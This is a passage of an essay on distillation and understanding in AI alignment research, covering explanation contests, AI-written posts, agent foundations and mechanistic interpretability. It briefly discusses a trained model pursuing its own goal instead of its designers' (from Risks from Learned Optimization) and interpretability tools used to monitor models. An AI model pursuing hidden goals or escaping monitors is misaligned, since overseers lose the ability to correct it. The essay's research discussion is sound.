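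Some readers didn't like this division of labor. A mathematician who replied to Wentworth was skeptical of expecting researchers to explain less themselves. Another reader doubted that distilling is a separate activity, because researchers also read things, get confused and then become less confused, though they might not write down how. Someone who does write it down may find that the original is wrong, and few people would deny that finding such an error is research.

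The call led fairly directly to contests and courses. An effective altruism group at UC Berkeley ran a student contest with a top prize of $2,500 and received 48 entries from 26 universities. Five people who worked on alignment judged the contest, with two scoring each entry. In 19 cases both judges scored the entry above their own average. If each judge had put about half the entries above average, you would expect about 12 such cases by chance and 24 with perfect agreement. So the judges partly agreed on what a good distillation looks like.

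Nobody tested whether the entries helped readers. The organizer and a few other people said they had learned from them, but justified the 130 to 150 hours spent running the contest mainly by the chance of finding future alignment researchers. That may well be a good reason to hold a contest, but Wentworth's purpose was to make existing research easier to use.

The organizers of a six-week course had similar trouble saying what they were aiming for. In *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022), they acknowledged that they didn't know what makes a distillation helpful. They planned for participants to meet in groups of three or four, form a hypothesis about it, write a distillation, and then reconsider the hypothesis.

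### What the distillations were worth

A reviewer of *Call For Distillers* later described the wave of distillation projects that followed it. The reviewer thought some of the results were great but many were "kinda meh", and had started to flinch at posts with "distillation" in the title. People were distilling things to learn about them, which was reasonable, but most of them weren't skilled yet. The reviewer also pointed out that the contests had produced distillations rather than the distillers Wentworth had asked for. This is one reader's impression, but it is what you'd expect if Olah and Carter were right about how hard the work is.

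One author worked for about three days on a distillation of one of Wentworth's posts, though understanding the mathematics took only two or three hours. Wentworth spent roughly two more hours answering questions and reading drafts. If three days means 24 working hours, the distillation would have to save about 52 readers half an hour each to make up for the time they both spent. The author doubted that it was worth much, because the original point now seemed fairly obvious and the explanation far too long. The author also thought Wentworth was a poor choice of subject, since he already wrote more clearly than most alignment researchers. The most valuable distillations probably required talking to people who were too busy to write their ideas down.

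Distilling other people's research is an obvious way for newcomers to start in a field, because the material is public and the result is easy to show to a funder. But an alignment researcher objected that good distillation requires a deep understanding of the whole field, and that newcomers will at best produce a decent summary. Both can be true if people distinguish summaries written to learn from summaries written to inform others. Writing a summary may teach its author a great deal even if nobody else needs it, and then nobody has to recommend it.

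Wentworth later agreed with a critic that his call hadn't addressed the main bottleneck, which was that hardly anyone knows how to produce great explanations reliably. He still thought great explainers should be unusually easy for funders to identify, because their work is visible and even people with less expertise can judge it. The contest scores only modestly support this. Explanations may also make readers feel they understand something when they don't, but Wentworth thought readers could mostly avoid this by trying to use what they had learned.

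The critic wanted people to study explanation itself. *Exposition as science* suggests that authors who introduce a concept should give four kinds of example. For prime numbers, 7 is an obvious example and 10 an obvious non-example. The number 2 is a surprising example if you expect primes to be odd, and 91 is a surprising non-example because it looks prime but equals $7\times13$. The post criticizes most textbooks for sticking mainly to the obvious examples. Another proposal was to sit beside a member of the intended audience and watch them read a draft while thinking aloud. This would at least measure the right thing, and it costs much less than a contest.

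*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, may be the best case for counting distillation as research. It discusses the possibility that training produces a model that pursues its own goal rather than the one the designers trained it on. Most people regard the paper as original research, but one alignment researcher considered it a distillation, and among the most valuable in the field, because many people in alignment were already using the ideas before the paper set them out. A newcomer replied that the paper had been very hard to read at first and had become much easier months later. So the paper could be a distillation for researchers and still need another one for beginners, much as Thurston's topologists and analysts needed different explanations of the same proof.

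If this counts as distillation, though, the term is broad. Hubinger and his colleagues were researchers writing down ideas from their own circle, and most readers had not seen those ideas fully stated before. The example is good evidence that organizing and naming known ideas can be a major contribution, but weaker evidence for a separate profession of explainers.

A clear explanation can also spread a mistake. Wiles's proof still had a gap in June 1993. An excellent intuitive account of it would have convinced more people, and would probably have left out the calculation where the gap was. Mathematicians could go back to the full manuscript. An alignment argument may have no equivalent, so readers may never learn about the shaky steps a distiller leaves out. One remedy is to criticize the work while explaining it. Among the first fifteen posts in the Alignment Forum's list of distillations,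 the two with the highest scores do this. One covers Wentworth's own work on natural abstractions, and the other covers a research program called shard theory. Scores only show what forum members like, but these members seem to value distillers who are willing to disagree with the original.

### Explanations written by AI

Language models can now produce a readable explanation of almost anything in a minute, which has made some explanations harder to publish. In *Attention Authors* (2025), the preprint server arXiv announced that its computer science category would only consider review articles and position papers that a journal or conference had already accepted after peer review. 404 Media quoted arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers easy to write, "especially papers not introducing new research results". arXiv called this stricter enforcement of an old rule. Even so,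 a survey of other people's work now has to pass peer review first, while a paper with a small new result does not, which is the opposite of what Olah and Carter wanted. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors now also risk a year's suspension if any kind of paper they submit contains unchecked AI output, such as citations of papers that don't exist.

The forums that publish much of the distillation in alignment have also become stricter about AI-written text. Early in 2026, LessWrong told authors to mark off any text that a language model had written or substantially edited. Its moderators argued that readers care about the thinking behind the words, and that it's bad if a reader asks why an author is so confident of a claim and the author turns out neither to have written it nor to believe it. EA Forum (2026) scans posts and labels them by how much AI writing they contain. Its moderators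 say that fully AI-written text is overwhelmingly likely to be low quality or off topic.

The LessWrong argument matters especially for distillation, because readers who can't follow the original rely on the distiller to have understood it. It also changes the calculation of time saved. Suppose a model does the writer's ten hours of work in a minute, and the explanation again saves 50 readers half an hour each. If each reader then needs half an hour to check whether it is correct, they have gained nothing. Many such explanations would also add to the noise that Olah and Carter counted as research debt.

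Experts can still save time this way. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, dictates drafts, has a model tidy them in the style of his earlier posts, and edits the result. He worried that the new labels would make readers dismiss such posts, but LessWrong's moderators said they wouldn't have flagged the ones in question. Another author was two-thirds of the way through a long series written similarly and saw nothing wrong with the drafts until rereading them. The author then found them nearly useless and replaced almost every sentence by hand. The drafts had seemed clear because they would have made sense to the author three months earlier, but they left out too much for almost anyone else. The author mostly blamed the dictation rather than the model.

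None of this shows that current models are bad at distilling. AI agents helped Karingula and Lovett simplify a difficult proof, but they could check the mathematics. An alignment researcher often has only an informal argument to check. Readers can also ask a model about a hard post themselves. This is more like the conversations Thurston valued than reading a published article is, and it may reduce the need for general explanations.

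Funders would then most need to pay for somebody who can tell whether an explanation is right. So far, programs have supported distillation mainly for short periods or as one part of a research project. AI Safety Info, a question-and-answer site that Miles started, offered distillers $2,500 a month for three months of full-time work in 2023. *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024* praises Magdalena Wache's "strong distillation work", but Wache had also produced a new formal treatment of causality between levels of abstraction.

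## Is understanding the goal in agent foundations and interpretability?

Researchers in agent foundations and interpretability often say they want to understand something, much as Thurston did, but few seem to have got the idea from him. Apart from Olah and Carter, the clearest references to him come from two mathematicians who wrote about AI in 2026.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, invites other mathematicians to work on AI safety. He adopts Thurston's claim that their profession exists to advance human understanding of mathematics. He adds that this understanding matters outside the profession, because students become AI engineers and use mathematicians' definitions to describe what they build. Levine wants mathematicians to look for the problems whose solutions would benefit humanity most, which is a different standard from Thurston's.

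In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, notes for a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Williamson (2026) quotes Thurston on the four-color theorem. Williamson thinks mathematicians settled on proof as a stand-in for understanding because understanding is hard to assess. Now that computers can supply proof without understanding, he wants the profession to change what it rewards. He also expects that a better understanding of AI systems could make them safer, but he doesn't apply Thurston's argument to this point. Other people reached similar views, apparently without drawing on Thurston.

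### Deconfusion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a research agenda on agent foundations in 2014. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that MIRI hoped such work would produce deconfusion, which he described as making people able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

His example was infinity, which confused him when he was ten. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, you can apparently subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that 8 is 0. Georg Cantor and later mathematicians cleared this up. Two collections have the same size if you can pair off their members, so adding eight items to an endless list doesn't change its size. But subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer. If you remove the even numbers from 1, 2, 3 and so on, infinitely many numbers remain, and if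 you remove everything above 8, only eight remain. People who learn this can think clearly about infinity without being as good at mathematics as Cantor.

Soares thought that alignment researchers were still at the earlier stage with words like "optimization". Nobody worries that a Go program will take over the world, because it only reasons about a Go board. The danger seems to begin when a system reasons about the real world, but he couldn't say precisely what reasoning about the real world means. Ancient hunter-gatherers did it well even though they believed that spirits filled the forest.

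Logical induction, which MIRI researchers published in 2016, was one of Soares's examples of progress. A mathematician may think an unproved conjecture is probably true, but standard probability theory doesn't allow for this, since it assumes that you already know everything that follows from your beliefs. As Levine describes it, a logical inductor sets a price each day for every arithmetical statement, as if the statement were a stock, while a slow process keeps proving theorems. The prices are good enough if no trader who computes efficiently and takes limited risk can make unlimited profits. Soares wrote that the paper mattered because a few years earlier he and his colleagues couldn't have written down any theory of sensible probabilities for mathematical facts, not because any single algorithm or theorem in it excited him.

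This is close to Thurston's view of theorems. Soares also had his own version of the complaint about credit for theorems. He knew of no venue in AI where researchers could report that they used to be confused about X and can now say Y. One difficulty is that Y usually sounds obvious once someone has said it.

But Thurston would probably have disliked the conclusion Soares drew. MIRI decided to keep most of its new results private by default, and told its researchers to treat exposition as a secondary priority. Soares argued that MIRI was in a hurry, that half-formed ideas would be of little use to outsiders, and that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry that an insight might help somebody build more powerful AI. He compared early deconfusion work to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism, which most scientists could ignore until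 James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. But Maxwell did this by reading Faraday's work, so the comparison doesn't fit well with a policy of secrecy.

Soares expected MIRI to lose feedback, collaborators and funding because of the policy. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, later came to feel that their alignment research had failed. Secrecy may have had little to do with this, but MIRI published so little of the later work that outsiders can't easily tell.

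### Finding the right definitions

It isn't obvious how to tell whether deconfusion has worked. An Alignment Forum member argued that alignment researchers lack a "mathematical mindset", and that people wrongly equate this with caring about proofs. On this view, mathematics is about definitions, and a powerful definition is one that leads to short proofs. The member's example was Felix Hausdorff's definition of a topological space, which specifies a set of points and says which collections of them count as "open", without mentioning distance. Earlier thinkers may not have meant this by "space", but the forum member thought they should have.

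Mathematicians could test Hausdorff's definition on results they already cared about. Agent foundations has far fewer such results, so a definition can look elegant for years without anyone finding out whether it is any good. Another forum member suggested the more modest check of writing a mathematical model or computer program that has the property in question. If you can't, you may understand the property less well than you think. The researcher on the other side of that discussion mostly agreed, but thought a concept could become useful well before anyone formalized it completely.

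Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that shows what a good formalization can do. It makes precise the vague question of whether a capable agent must have a model of the world. A thermostat seems to manage without one when it controls a heater, but if you connect it to an air conditioner instead, it will keep cooling a room that is already too cold. An agent that still did well after many such changes would need to keep track of what causes what. According to the theorem, for almost all decision problems of a certain type, if an agent chooses nearly as well as possible after each change, you can work out an approximate causal model of its environment from its choices alone.

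Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments. Treatment B cures 40% of all patients, and treatment A only works on patients with a hidden trait. An experimenter varies the share of patients who have the trait, and the agent switches from B to A when the share passes one half. At that point the agent must rate the two treatments as equally good. If $p$ is the rate at which it expects A to cure patients with the trait, then $0.5p=0.4$, so the agent is acting as if A cures 80% of them. The proof repeats this step until it has recovered the whole model.

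The theorem requires the experimenter to know what the agent is trying to achieve, because otherwise the same behavior fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. It also doesn't show how the agent represents the model internally, or whether it does. But somebody could use the theorem to design an experiment. Levine's list of open problems includes how many trials this would take if the experimenter could only observe the agent's individual choices.

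### Does agent foundations need experiments?

Some people in the field don't think experiments would help them. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, describes spending his time reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems. He wants to understand something in the real world, namely agents, so he isn't doing pure mathematics. But the powerful agents he cares about don't exist yet, and building one to study would be too dangerous. He also thinks current AI systems don't show the phenomenon he is trying to understand.

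Altair mainly argues that researchers have enough facts about agents but are "lacking understanding of the information we already have". He compares his work to the theory of computation. Alan Turing worked out what computers can and can't do before anyone had built a modern one, and people developed much of the theory of quantum computing before they had quantum computers.

The longest reply came from a reader who doesn't work on AI safety, who argued that a proof gives you no assurance about the world until you have shown that its assumptions hold there. People remember the pure mathematics that later turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't. The critic also thought that computation might be unusual in having such a neat theory. And Altair does have agents to study, since humans and current AI models are both somewhat agentic, and the models are easy to test.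 If a theory of agents doesn't apply to either, it's hard to see why anyone should trust it to describe the first dangerous AI system.

Someone else answered that many basic scientific concepts came from thought first, including Einstein's account of simultaneity and Turing's machines. They added that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a few great successes may justify a method that usually fails. The critic replied that scientists refined those ideas by testing them, and that the purpose of experiments is to discard bad theories.

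Erwin Schrödinger's guess about heredity gives some support to both sides. In 1944 he argued that the hereditary material must be stable, like a crystal, but not repeat itself, because a repeating pattern can't store much information. This helped biologists know what to look for, but they needed X-ray images to find the structure of DNA.

Overall, I think the critic has the stronger argument. Altair is right that no experiment can show what follows from a definition. But he admits that the field doesn't yet know which mathematical objects are the right ones, and evidence about real agents is relevant to that question. His historical examples are also weaker than they look. Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in logic, whether a mechanical procedure could decide every mathematical statement, and wasn't an attempt to build better computers. Altair also cites the nuclear physicists who got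 the first detonations mostly right, but they had made many measurements beforehand.

### Explaining a neural network

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it a "strange paradox" that people know every number in a neural network and can calculate exactly what it will do with any input, but still don't understand it well enough to predict and control it. Similarly, a reader of a 13-million-line formal proof can see every step and still not understand the proof.

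Mechanistic interpretability tries to close this gap by breaking a network into parts that people can understand. The most ambitious hope was to do this for an entire model, so that researchers could look for a dangerous goal directly instead of guessing from the model's behavior.

They have come closest with very small networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how one network adds numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 plus 20 gives 7. The network treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

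$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

Here $w$ is $2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. To score a possible answer $c$, the network in effect computes $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. If it only used $k=1$, the right answer would score 1 and the wrong answers on either side of it would score about 0.998. Adding up the scores for several values of $k$ makes the right answer stand out, because it is the only one that scores 1 for every $k$.

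Park (2026) concludes from this, in *Automation Without Understanding*, that the researchers could decode the network only because they already knew this kind of mathematics and recognized it. The point is very like Thurston's, though Park doesn't mention him. In Thurston's terms, the researchers had the mental infrastructure. Perhaps nobody has it yet for much of what goes on in large models, and Williamson writes that the field is far from understanding them.

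It's also hard to know when an explanation is good enough. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a way to measure this. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. You can prove such a bound without understanding the network by running every possible input. With four numbers between 0 and 63, that means $64^4$ inputs, or about 16.8 million. If you know how the network finds the largest number, one argument can cover many inputs, so the proof is shorter.

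Gross and his colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs with different random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Judging proofs by length partly avoids Williamson's problem of proofs without understanding, because an exhaustive proof is long. The main obstacle was that the explanations left out many small errors with no visible pattern, and these added up.

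Wilson Wu and colleagues soon used the method on networks that had learned operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, while other researchers' published explanations gave no useful guarantee. So the method can expose an explanation that only seems complete. But these networks are all tiny, and the errors Gross found would presumably be much worse in a large one.

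A complete explanation of thinking may not exist. A 2025 Alignment Forum essay compared understanding thinking to understanding mathematics, where more always remains to be discovered than people have discovered so far. An account of the algorithm a system started with won't cover the new ways of thinking it keeps inventing. A reader objected that a fairly simple learning algorithm could produce all those ways of thinking, and that people could understand that algorithm. That may well be true, but understanding the algorithm wouldn't be very reassuring if the danger comes from what the system has learned.

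### Understanding as a means

Several interpretability researchers have since given up on a complete account as their main aim. In late 2025 Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued for "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and check their progress on tasks with measurable results. His team had worked for a long time on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate a network's activity into meaningful components. When the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, a much simpler method worked better than the autoencoders.

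David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, responded by defending curiosity. The obvious argument for his side is that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will be useful. Park gives a good example from mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about points one unit apart using class field towers, which number theorists had developed for entirely different reasons. The argument is weaker if you need results soon, because that theory took about a century to develop.

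Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change on December 3, 2026. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team would concentrate on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic already used such tools to monitor its models, but the team didn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

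The biggest difference from mathematics is that an alignment researcher who helps other people think more clearly has succeeded only if somebody uses that understanding to make an AI system safer. Thurston would count the clearer thinking itself as success for a mathematician. A monitor could be valuable even if nobody knows why it works, and a correct theory of agents could come too late to be useful.

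The case for putting understanding first is still strong. If you don't know why a monitor works, you can't tell when it will stop working, and the next model may be different enough to break it. Somebody also has to decide what to measure. In Levine's example, a company wants its content recommendations to benefit users, but it never defines "benefit" and instead measures the time they spend on the platform. Content that makes people angry or anxious can then score highly. Formal proofs don't remove this problem. Park wants AI systems to state their most important claims in a form computers can check, but points out that a valid proof can rest on false premises or address a badly specified question.

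The main objection to making understanding the goal is that alignment researchers may not have time for it. The geometrization conjecture went unproved for about two decades, but the delay put nobody in danger. Levine reports that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete with about a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would double twelve times in seven years, growing by a factor of about 4,000. A researcher who spends those years on a theory of agents may finish it when AI systems are far more capable. Sharing understanding can also do harm in AI if it helps somebody build a dangerous system sooner, a risk Thurston didn't face in sharing his ideas about three-manifolds.

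But governments and companies could change the deadline. Levine suggests that it may be safest not to build superhuman AI until there is a sound science of it, and notes that a bill to ban superintelligence has been introduced in the UK House of Commons. A ban that worked would give researchers some of the time that mathematicians usually have.
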